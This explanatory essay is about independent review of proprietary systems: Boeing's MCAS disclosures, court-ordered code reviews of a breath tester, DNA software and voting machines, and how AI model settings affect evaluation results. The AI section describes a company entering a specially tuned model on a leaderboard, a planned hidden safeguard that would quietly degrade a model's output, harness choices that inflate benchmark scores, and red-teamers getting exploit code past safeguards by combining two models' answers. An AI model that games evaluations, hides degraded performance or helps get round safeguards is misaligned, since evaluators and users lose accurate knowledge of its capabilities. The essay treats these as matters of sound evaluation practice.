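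Boeing had told the FAA's training staff that MCAS could activate only in a wind-up turn, so it needed no special training. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that one of its employees had realised that MCAS was "running rampant" at ordinary flying speeds. He wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing did not correct what it had told the FAA, and later reminded the agency of its agreement to leave MCAS out of the training report. Pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS either.

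According to the FAA's chronology, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, of deceiving the agency in March 2022. The word "unknowingly" in his message suggests that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion. If so, Boeing had failed to pass on the information internally as well as to the regulator.

In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and five months later another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In a twenty-month review, the FAA traced most of the contributing causes to MCAS, which could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

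Ordinary testing was unlikely to expose this, because it appeared only when a sensor failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it, or the cockpit warnings that would go off at the same time. An engineer who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor could have asked for that test.

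### The 2020 disclosure duty

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must now require makers of transport-category planes, which include airliners, to submit "safety critical information", even where the FAA has delegated certification work to the maker's own staff. That information includes:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it controls the plane or changes its flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew
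- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle, and how they show pilots which mode they are in
- any failure or operating condition that the maker expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
- any poor handling quality that meets the rules only because software corrects it
- a safety assessment of these automatic systems, and of any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

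The maker must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter what it has submitted. The FAA must review proposed systems at several milestones to see whether a change has made them novel or unusual, and to ensure that the flight manuals describe any system that acts without the crew's command and explain what pilots should do if it fails.

A company that knowingly violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it when setting the amount. An individual who knowingly makes a false statement on the company's behalf can also face a penalty, and loses any airline transport pilot certificate they hold. Because $1 million is small compared with the price of an airliner, the threat to an employee's licence or the aircraft's approval may be a stronger deterrent.

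The duty closely matches what went wrong with MCAS. Boeing would have had to describe it as a system that acts without the crew's command and as software that corrects poor handling, report the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in how far it could move the stabilizer, and accept a description in the manuals. But the law requires disclosure to the FAA's administrator without specifying which offices must receive the information. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger MCAS while its training staff did not, and the same could happen again unless the agency circulates what it receives. Prosecution would also be harder if engineers enlarged a system without telling the employees who deal with the FAA, because the omission must be made "knowingly".

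Congress left the form and timing of the submissions to the FAA, which published draft guidance in 2023 on what manufacturers should provide. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the duty works, because FAA policy forbids releasing an applicant's proprietary data without the applicant's written permission.

### Flyers Rights v. FAA

While the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again, the passengers' group FlyersRights (2023) tried to obtain flight test results, safety analyses and details of the proposed fixes. It wanted independent experts to evaluate the plane, according to Air Freight News' *FlyersRights, Aviation experts cast doubt on safety of Boeing 737 MAX ungrounding* (2020). The FAA found more than 100 relevant documents and withheld or redacted most of them under Exemption 4. FlyersRights sued and lost, both in the trial court in 2021 and on appeal in June 2023.

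FlyersRights accepted that Boeing customarily kept the information private, which the exemption requires. It argued that Boeing had lost any expectation of secrecy because the FAA had promised transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel replied that general promises of openness were not an explicit commitment to release these documents.

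FlyersRights also asked for the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions. The court allowed the agency to withhold comments that would reveal what Boeing had submitted. The group argued that the methods Boeing used to show compliance amounted to secret law, since they determined whether the plane was legal. The court disagreed because Boeing had devised the methods for this aircraft and they bound nobody else.

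The last dispute was whether the FAA could have released more by cutting out only the sensitive parts. Boeing's representative said that even the tables of contents gave competitors "a roadmap" to its methods, and the court was satisfied with the agency's review. According to the Justice Department's summary of the trial court's decision, *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2021), the FAA said that the safety descriptions it had published were in layman's terms, while the analyses it withheld contained Boeing's technical data. Outside experts therefore could not check the reasoning behind the approval of the repaired MCAS.

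Boeing had a legitimate interest in this secrecy, because its methods of winning certification could help a competitor. European and Canadian regulators also provided some check on the FAA's judgement by doing their own reviews and test flights before letting the 737 MAX back into their airspace. But the people asking for the documents had reason not to rely on the FAA, which had first approved the plane without fully understanding MCAS.

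FlyersRights wanted experts to study the documents, and a confidentiality agreement could have bound those experts. But a court hearing a freedom-of-information request can't order a confidential release, because a document released to one requester is in effect available to everyone. Congress can arrange confidential access in other ways. The 2020 Act also created a panel of outside and government experts to examine the safety culture of companies to which the FAA delegates work. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and published its findings in 2024. It did not reassess MCAS, but its work shows that experts outside the certifying staff can review a company's internal papers without making them public.

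In its *Letter to Judiciary Comm. on Freedom of Information Act Reform*, FlyersRights asks Congress to go further and restore the test that courts used before 2019. This would help requesters, but even under the old test the FAA might have won by showing that release would do Boeing substantial competitive harm.

### Every function, or only the critical ones

Car and aircraft rules differ in how a function gets onto the list.

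| | US cars | EU cars under Euro 7 | US airliners since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker lists | Anything that senses a condition and alters emission controls | Auxiliary strategies, minus those that meet an exception | Automatic flight controls, serious failures, and handling that depends on software |
| What it must add | A justification, in detail if the function weakens the controls | Evidence, triggers, and the effect on emissions | Failure modes and a safety assessment |
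| What outsiders get | Usually little | The formal package, for recognised third parties | A description in the pilots' manuals |

Listing only the critical functions keeps the file short, but the maker has to decide which functions are critical. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a grade below hazardous and catastrophic. A law limited to those two higher grades would not have covered MCAS. The 2020 Act would cover it because two of the Act's categories depend on what the software does, regardless of the severity the maker assigns to a failure.

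Listing every function reduces the need for that judgement but creates more paperwork. Reviewers can miss a problem in a long file, as they did in the scattered documents on MCAS. Europe's 100-page limit and the American practice of asking for a detailed justification only when a function weakens emission control both help reviewers focus on the entries that matter. For software that can override a person or switch off a protection, a short entry for every function and a full explanation of the risky ones seems better than a list that starts from the maker's own risk ratings.

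A broad list also makes an omission easier to prove. The EPA could object to Fiat Chrysler's undeclared software before it knew what the software was for. To penalise an aircraft maker under the 2020 Act, the FAA would have to show that the missing information fell into one of the listed categories and that the company knowingly left it out.

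## How outside experts have examined secret code

FlyersRights could not get its experts confidential access to Boeing's files, but a court can order such access when a case depends on secret material. Under a protective order, the company must show its secrets to named people, and the court can punish anyone who passes them on. Election officials can get similar access by refusing to let counties use a product until experts have examined it.

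Courts and officials have used these powers to obtain source code, the instructions that programmers write and computers carry out. Source code often contains much of the configuration as well.

### The terms of a confidential review

The accredited reviewers of medical devices work under standing rules, but the terms of a code review usually have to be negotiated each time. The two sides, or a judge, have to settle seven points:

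- Who chooses the expert. A maker with a veto can keep out its toughest critics, while an expert chosen by its opponents may not convince anyone else.
- What the maker hands over. Bug reports and change logs show which faults the maker already knew about, and an expert who can run the program can test a suspicion instead of only reading.
- Where the expert reads the code, and whether the maker watches.
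- What notes the expert may take, and who keeps them.
- What the expert promises, and the penalty for breaking the promise.
- Who pays.
- What the expert may publish.

### The breath tester in *State v. Chun*

In New Jersey, a driver with 0.08% or more alcohol in the blood is guilty of drunk driving, and police usually prove it with a breath test. By the mid-2000s, most counties used the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics. Twenty people charged in Middlesex County argued that courts shouldn't rely on it. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), Justice Hoens describes how a dispute over the device's code delayed the case.

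Draeger said its code was proprietary, refused to disclose it, and declined an invitation to join the proceedings. Michael Patrick King, the retired judge whom the court had appointed to hear the evidence, concluded that he could hold this refusal against the machine, but after four months of hearings he found it generally reliable. His evidence on accuracy came from black-box tests, in which examiners give the machine samples with a known alcohol content and check the readings. Hoens saw "rather considerable force" in the argument that if the readings are right, it matters little how the machine gets them. But Draeger then asked to join the case, and the court used the opportunity to give the defendants access to the code.

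Under the 2007 order in the New Jersey Supreme Court case *State v. Chun*, the defendants had to propose an independent software firm and pay for its work. Draeger could object and suggest another, and King would choose if the two sides couldn't agree. The firm would have ninety days to report on a single question, whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

The two sides didn't agree, and King told the court that he was not well equipped to choose. The court then let each side hire its own firm. The defendants used Base One Technologies and Draeger used SysTest Labs. The firms reached different conclusions, so King heard ten more days of testimony. Hoens's opinion deals with four features of the code.

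| Feature | What it did | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (writing data past the space reserved for it) | Could make the machine overlook the lowest reading and report a higher one when a driver gave three breath samples | Correct the code, and recalculate every past result based on three samples |
| Fuel-cell correction | Raised the reading of one of the two sensors to make up for its ageing | Acceptable, but recalibrate every six months instead of every year |
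| Weighted average | Gave more weight to measurements late in the breath | Acceptable, because that air comes from deepest in the lungs |
| Disabled error check | Left the machine unable to shut itself down after a severe fault | Switch the check back on |

Only the overflow could produce a wrong result. Each sample gave two readings, but the program had reserved space for only four, so a third sample caused an overflow. The machine took a third sample only when the first two disagreed too much, which Hoens thought might ordinarily happen with up to 5% of drivers. The earlier hearings had not revealed the fault, probably because checks on known samples don't normally require a third sample.

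Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the most serious error. Draeger's programmer then admitted that he had caused it and said he hadn't corrected it because the case was still pending. Although their own firm did not find the error, the defendants gained a good deal from the order because Draeger had to have its code examined and its programmer had to answer questions in public.

Both software firms missed the fuel-cell correction, which became known only because the programmer disclosed it. The omission was significant because Draeger had promoted the machine as using two independent measurements, but the correction adjusted one using the other. Hoens said this undercut Draeger's marketing claims, though not the machine's general reliability. The day after King's second report, Draeger's press release *Report from NJ Supreme Court-Appointed Special Master Confirms Scientific Reliability*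 still advertised "two different and independent measuring systems". In the same release, Draeger boasted that no rival's code had been through such a review, which shows how a maker that comes through an examination reasonably well can use it to sell the product.

The defendants' expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors. The court regarded most of them as matters of style, because nobody had shown that they changed a result.

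One of the most important faults was the tolerance setting, which is how far readings may differ before the machine asks for another sample. King had criticised it before anyone outside Draeger read the code. The version in use allowed twice the difference permitted earlier. The court restored the narrower range and barred the use of results outside it as proof of guilt. The wide tolerance had also hidden the overflow, because fewer drivers had to give a third sample.

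The court ordered several changes that would help later evaluators. It required the machine to print its software version on every result, allowed only Draeger to alter the code, and required specific public notice of future revisions. Draeger also had to offer training to defence lawyers at a reasonable price. Hoens's published opinion describes the algorithms and the overflow in detail without reproducing the code.

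Reading the code could not have prevented the largest known failure involving the same machine. A police sergeant skipped a required temperature check when calibrating the machines, which affected more than 20,000 tests. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that results from machines calibrated without the check were unreliable.

### The DNA program in *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017 police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his path. The DNA on the revolver was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver and the mask.

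TrueAllele is meant for samples that are very small or contain DNA from several people. It uses a statistical model to calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed with how probable they are if an unrelated person did. The ratio depends on many programmed assumptions, such as how often a fragment of DNA goes undetected.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the defence asked for Cybergenetics' code and development records before questioning Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert. Cybergenetics offered an inspection, and the defence proposed different terms. The New Jersey Appellate Division's decision sets out both proposals.

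| | Cybergenetics' offer | Defence proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | No commercial, research or employment interest in competing products | No commercial or employment interest in competing products |
| Place | Chosen by the company, with a supervisor and video recording | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Notes | Handwritten, and surrendered to the company | Notes, extracts and screenshots for the expert's report |
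| Penalty | Automatic $1,000,000 fine, plus liability for all consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Cybergenetics later agreed to let the expert keep the notes but left most of the other terms unchanged. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he couldn't run the code and that a ban on email would stop him consulting specialists in biology and statistics. He also doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The company's concern about rivals was fair, since Perlin counted at least ten groups with similar software, but the defence had already agreed to exclude anyone who worked for those groups. The remaining disagreement was mostly about the expert's working conditions and liability for mistakes.

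The trial judge refused to order disclosure in 2020, but the appeal judges reversed that decision in February 2021. They held that a defendant can have access under a protective order if there is a particular need for it. To decide this, a trial judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the company's property can be protected, and anything else relevant to the case. The defence could have the code along with records of testing, design, bugs and changes.

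Pickett had a strong need to see the code because the prosecution wanted to use a program that no New Jersey court had yet accepted. Prosecutors eventually conceded that no outsider had examined the code. According to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, Cybergenetics had claimed trade secrecy in more than ten earlier cases, and the courts had sided with it every time.

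The judges left the trial court to write the protective order but said it must have "teeth". They named licence suspension, professional discipline and criminal contempt as possible penalties, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*. These penalties apply to deliberate or careless misconduct, and a judge decides the punishment, whereas Cybergenetics' fine would have been automatic.

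The ruling gave Pickett the right to see TrueAllele's code but did not establish whether the software works properly. No widely known review of the code has come out of the case, so the public record doesn't show whether access would have weakened or strengthened the evidence against him.

### Are validation studies enough?

Rebecca Wexler, an American law professor, argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege, which lets its holder withhold relevant evidence, in criminal trials. In 2015 a California appeal court had allowed Cybergenetics to withhold TrueAllele's code from a murder defendant on that ground. Wexler argues mainly that the privilege is unnecessary, because judges can already reject irrelevant requests and issue protective orders, as they routinely do when companies sue each other. She also argues that it is unfair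 to give someone facing prison less access to evidence than a business gets in a dispute over money.

*Pickett* gives defendants less access to code than Wexler wants. New Jersey law still recognises a trade-secret privilege, except where it would conceal fraud or cause injustice, and a defendant must show a particular need before getting the code. Under Wexler's proposal, a court order would protect a company's secrets, but there would be no special presumption against disclosure.

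The vendors reply that validation studies provide the information a court needs. In these studies, laboratory staff mix DNA from known people and check whether the program includes the right people and excludes the others. Perlin cited more than thirty validation studies and publications. He also estimated that reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The vendors have a good point about efficiency, because a study tests the whole program on realistic data, while a reader can spend months on untidy code that always gives the right answer.

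The studies must, though, cover mixtures similar to those in the case and use the same version of the software. Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, told the judges in *Pickett* that the version used in the case was newer than every study cited. Perlin or his employees had taken part in many of the studies, which is common with a new method but gives a court less reason to rely on those studies alone.

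Checking a likelihood ratio is also harder than checking a breath test. An examiner can prepare a solution containing 0.10% alcohol and see whether the machine reads 0.10. A laboratory that mixes DNA from three people knows who is in the sample, but it has no independently known correct ratio to compare with the program's result. A program could identify the right people and still exaggerate the strength of the evidence, which a jury has to weigh.

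The appeal judges relied heavily on the examples of two competing DNA programs. New York City's medical examiner developed one of them, the Forensic Statistical Tool, which was used in thousands of prosecutions. The judges said that a 2017 code review showed this tool was unreliable, and that analysts found errors in the other program, STRmix, after its makers had to reveal its code in 2015. According to Upturn, the New York program did not carry out the methods described in its validation studies, a mismatch that a study of the intended method can't detect. But Adams, the expert who examined the New York code, was also working for Pickett, so the two cases do not provide fully separate expert opinions.

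*Chun* offers some support to both sides. Black-box testing correctly showed that the Alcotest was accurate in most situations and reassured the court that the newly disclosed fuel-cell correction was not distorting the results, but it did not reveal the overflow. A court with both kinds of evidence can use the code to find conditions worth testing, then use the tests to see whether a suspicious line changes the results.

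### California's review of voting machines

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, asked the University of California to examine the electronic voting systems the state had approved. Matt Bishop led the accessibility study and the "red teams", which tried to break into the machines. David Wagner led the reviews of source code and documents. Matt Blaze, who led the team reading Sequoia's code, wrote in *California voting systems code review now released* that a total of 42 researchers from around the country worked for about two months.

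Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia took part, but the other five vendors that Bowen approached did not, according to Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* (2008). Four of the five had no plans to operate in California after the end of the year, and the fifth, ES&S, missed the deadline. The clerk of Los Angeles County, which used an ES&S system, told electionline Weekly (2007) that Diebold and Hart had also been late with their code and their payments for the review, without consequences. The vendors therefore paid at least part of the cost.

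The Diebold team found serious design flaws that an attacker could use to change the outcome of an election. The Hart team expected many of the attacks it found to be extremely hard to detect and correct. The red teams showed that they could compromise every system.

The red teams tested the machines without assuming that county officials would take precautions such as sealing and guarding them. The findings therefore show what a capable attacker with access could do, not that anyone had altered a vote. The vendors criticised the red-team reports when they came out. But election officials can judge whether locks and seals are enough only after learning which attacks those measures have to prevent.

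Bowen acted within days of the first reports. She withdrew approval of the Diebold, Sequoia and main Hart systems and then approved them again with conditions, according to Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*. One condition, reported by the digital-rights group EFF, required officials to stop using any Diebold or Sequoia voting device that crashed and to check all its votes by hand. Bowen also withdrew approval of the ES&S system because the company had not complied. This addressed Schneier's earlier complaint that vendors would learn to avoid reviews if they faced no penalty for refusing.

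California published the teams' reports, including the three source code reviews, along with a statement by Wagner on how to protect security-sensitive information. Officials, voters and competitors could read about the flaws, but the vendors' code stayed private.

### Sequoia's warning in New Jersey

Sequoia had shown its code to California's reviewers in 2007, but the next year it threatened to sue to stop a smaller examination in New Jersey. After some of its AVC Advantage machines reported incorrect party totals in the February 2008 presidential primary, Union County officials planned to send machines to Edward Felten and Andrew Appel, computer scientists at Princeton University.

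Edwin Smith, a Sequoia vice-president, emailed the professors that this would break the county's licence agreement and that the company had retained lawyers. In the text that the blogger Friedman published, Smith also said Sequoia would act against publication of its software, "its behavior, reports regarding same". Like the licence clauses that ban benchmarks, this threat went well beyond protecting a trade secret, because a machine's behaviour includes the totals it prints on election night.

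Union County dropped the study. Sequoia said it had commissioned its own independent review, but Felten objected that Sequoia should not choose and pay the investigator, as CRN's *New Jersey Clerks Want Sequoia E-Voting Investigated* reports.

The professors instead got access through a lawsuit that campaigners had brought against the state over the machines in 2004. Appel was already an expert witness for the campaigners, and the judge, Linda Feinberg, ordered an independent examination. Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues report in *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine* that they had the hardware and source code for one month and that the court let them describe almost everything they learned.

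Their expert report, *Insecurities and Inaccuracies of the Sequoia AVC Advantage 9.00H DRE Voting Machine* (2008), appeared that October in redacted form. The team had taken seven minutes to replace a memory chip with one carrying software that could steal votes. New Jersey's election officials publicly defended the machines. Like the California red teams, Appel and colleagues demonstrated a vulnerability, not an actual theft.

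The licence clause made a county back down but didn't stop a judge. Sequoia's position in the two states suggests that its willingness to share code depended less on the code's secrecy than on the consequences of refusing. In California it could have lost the right to sell its machines, while Union County had no comparable power over it.

### Leaks, time and money

None of these reviews led to a well-known leak of source code. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out less visible misuse, which makers fear when evaluators change employers. The best-known leak of voting-machine code happened earlier, in 2003, and didn't involve reviewers. Diebold's code turned up on an unprotected company server, and computer scientists studied it without needing permission.

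The reviews also took far less time than Perlin's estimate for TrueAllele. The *Chun* order allowed ninety days, the Californian teams took two months, and the Princeton group had one month. The comparison is rough, since the programs differ in size and the reviewers were looking for faults that could affect the result, not trying to understand every line. Time pressure can also lead reviewers to miss things, as both firms in *Chun* did with the fuel-cell correction.

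Paying for the expert has been the harder problem. When New Jersey replaced the Alcotest 7110 with the newer 9510, prosecutors again asked for a statewide ruling on its reliability. In May 2023 the state Supreme Court took up the case of a driver, Colleen Cunningham, and paused many other drunk-driving cases until it could decide. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025) describes the dispute that followed over who should pay her experts.

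Cunningham earned or owned too much to qualify for help from the public defender's office. She said it was unfair to make her pay for a test case for the whole state just because prosecutors had picked hers. The state replied that if it paid, it would have to oversee choices such as which experts she hired, and that would create a conflict of interest. The judge in charge of the hearings sided with her, but the Supreme Court overruled him. In July 2025 the court agreed to make the state pay for daily transcripts but again refused to make it pay for her experts.

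She then withdrew her challenge. The court considered funding its own experts or adding other defendants, but decided that either would only cause more delay. It dismissed the case in December 2025, more than two and a half years after the pause began. Prosecutors can now use results from the 9510 even though no court has finished a statewide examination of it like the one its predecessor went through. Drivers can still challenge the machine in their own cases if they can pay for an expert.

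## Which settings change the behaviour of an AI model

A company can sell one AI model as several products that behave differently, whereas a breath tester does one job with a fixed program. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, include OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Each model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which the company sets by training. The weights determine what the model can do, and the other settings determine how much of that ability a particular user can access.

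Most outside testers have black-box access, so they see some of the settings and have to infer the others.

| Setting | What it does | What a tester with an ordinary account can see |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The saved copy of the weights, taken at one point in training | A product name, sometimes with a version date |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's first message | The text, if the tester wrote it or the company publishes it |
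| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through a problem before it answers | The level, if the product offers a choice |
| Sampling | How the software picks each next piece of text from the candidates the model rates | A few controls, on some services |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code or operate a computer | Usually which tools exist, less often how the company set them up |
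| Harness and context management | Feed the model its tasks and decide what it remembers in a long session | Everything in the tester's own harness, little of the company's |
| Safeguards | Refuse, block or flag some requests | Refusals and notices, but not what triggers them |
| Routing | Sends some requests to a different model | Only what the company announces |
| Access tier | Gives some customers looser safeguards or extra features | The tester's own tier, and any published rules for the others |

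### The checkpoint and the Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Companies save many checkpoints during training, and an evaluator may not get the one that goes on sale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change significantly during a 20-day pre-release evaluation.

A dispute in April 2025 showed how much the checkpoint can matter. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised its score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, but Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that nobody could download. When LMArena later added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the tuning in the small print of a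 chart. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they tightened their rules.

LMArena could correct the record within days because Meta had published the weights of the released version. If a company keeps its weights private, LMArena has to rely on the company to say which version it is ranking.

### The system prompt

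A model's system prompt can change both its behaviour and its rank against other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, compares Fable 5.1 without a system prompt to Fable 5.1 with a near-final version of the prompt for Anthropic's consumer chat app.

| Test | No system prompt | Chat app's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered without helping the harm | 94.67% | 99.53% |
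| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm handled appropriately throughout | 60% | 94% |
| Long conversations about child safety handled appropriately throughout | 84% | 100% |

The figures for long conversations are uncertain, with a margin of 14 percentage points either way on the 60%. On harmful requests, an older model, Claude Opus 5, did better than Fable 5.1 without a prompt (96.34%) but worse with one (98.54%). A tester who used only one set-up could therefore pick the wrong model as the safer one.

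A business that builds its own product on Claude writes its own prompt, so it doesn't automatically get the protection shown in the right-hand column. Neither column shows exactly what users get, because Anthropic ran these tests without some of its production safeguards, such as live monitoring.

### Reasoning effort and the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which compares OpenAI's newest model at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses.

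The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue from a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
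|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from runs that differed in both effort and harness. Changing only the harness made a difference of 35.9 percentage points at max effort and 45.1 at high effort.

Reasoning effort mattered a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other. Even in the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. An evaluator who changed one setting at a time in one harness could therefore misjudge how much effort matters in the other.

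OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why the harness might matter so much. The harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text.

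OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do. The argument is sound if the evaluator wants to know what customers can do with the product, though OpenAI also benefits from a test that gives its model a higher score. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairer way to compare companies, because each model gets the same minimal interface and must select what information to keep. The Standard harness is also easier to inspect, since the Provider Adapter keeps reasoning that ARC Prize can't read. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

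For a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, the higher score would be more relevant, because an attacker can use whichever harness works best.

Scores can mislead when they don't name the harness used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 99.9% in its opening paragraphs without naming the harness there. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol.

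The default effort level also varies by product. Fable 5.1 starts at high effort in Anthropic's coding tool and at medium in its chat app, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A benchmark score at maximum effort may therefore not reflect the performance that chat app users normally get.

### Sampling, repeated attempts and tools

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the sampling settings control how the software chooses among them. The best-known setting, temperature, controls how often the software picks less likely pieces. A model can therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next with identical settings, so evaluators need to report how many attempts they allowed and how they counted successes.

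Evaluators may also prompt the model to continue. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit and counted how many of 16 steps towards a working attack it completed. The model averaged 11.80 steps in one uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 when the harness prompted it to keep trying if it gave up early.

Tools can change the gap between two models as well as their scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Fable 5.1 without tools and 65.0% with them. Opus 5's score rose from 56.6% to 63.6%, so tools reduced the gap from 4.3 points to 1.4. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a third harness. Astra wrote its own software for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of guards. ARC Prize says that such results measure the model and its tools together, and that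 its human players had no equivalent help.

### One model under two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and computer security. It gives Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in those areas, to customers it has vetted. It began this arrangement in June with the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

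When Fable's filters flag a request, they often send it to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the first Fable sent certain cyber, biology, chemistry and model-copying requests to Claude Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.1, flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology or AI research go to Opus 5.

A score for Fable 5.1 can therefore partly reflect another model's work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results. On a computer-use test, Anthropic gave Fable zero for any task the safeguards interrupted, while on other tests it counted the weaker model's work. It published no separate Fable scores for cyber tests, because the filters intervened so consistently that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus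 4.8.

Routing can change how a product behaves as well as how capable it is. When Anthropic ran simulated conversations with Fable's filters and routing switched on, it found slightly more bad behaviour on several measures, because the older models that received some of the requests behave somewhat worse. The older models are also less able to help with serious harm.

Users can at least see this kind of routing. In June, Anthropic planned a safeguard for Fable 5 that users would not see, which applied to requests about developing rival frontier models. According to the card for Fable 5, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal state or slightly adjusting its weights. A tester measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research would have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic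 had reduced it. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, according to a *Wired* article cited by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. The reversal came within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card.

The name Mythos 5.1 doesn't identify one configuration either. Anthropic uses it for at least four:

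- the product for vetted customers, with looser safeguards for their field
- the model with safeguards off, in the cyber tests
- the model with no system prompt and without the extra production safeguards, in the tests of harmful requests
- the model with every filter except the cyber ones and no routing to other models, in one set of simulated conversations

Anthropic says which configuration it used in each part of the report, but someone quoting a "Mythos 5.1 score" from a news story probably won't know which configuration produced it.

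Access tiers can also affect what a tester can do. From 1 September 2026, anyone opening a new account to build software on Claude could not edit the model's earlier replies while keeping its earlier reasoning. Existing accounts were unaffected at first. Anthropic made the change to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning, but a tester with a new account might have been unable to repeat an experiment run from an account opened a week earlier.

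### Why evaluators may need two configurations

An evaluator who wants to know what the public can do with a product should test the version on sale, with its safeguards on. To learn what the underlying model can do, the evaluator needs a version with the safeguards off. This second test matters because users may find ways around the safeguards and thieves might steal the weights. The company also needs the results to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

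Anthropic's cyber tests show how much results can differ with safeguards off and on. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so it overstates the danger to someone browsing the web. Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by combining Fable's answers with those of a weaker model.

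The two sets of tests used different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable. But someone who saw only the Firefox result might think any customer could get such exploits from the model, and someone who saw only the Trajectory Labs result might think the model couldn't write them.

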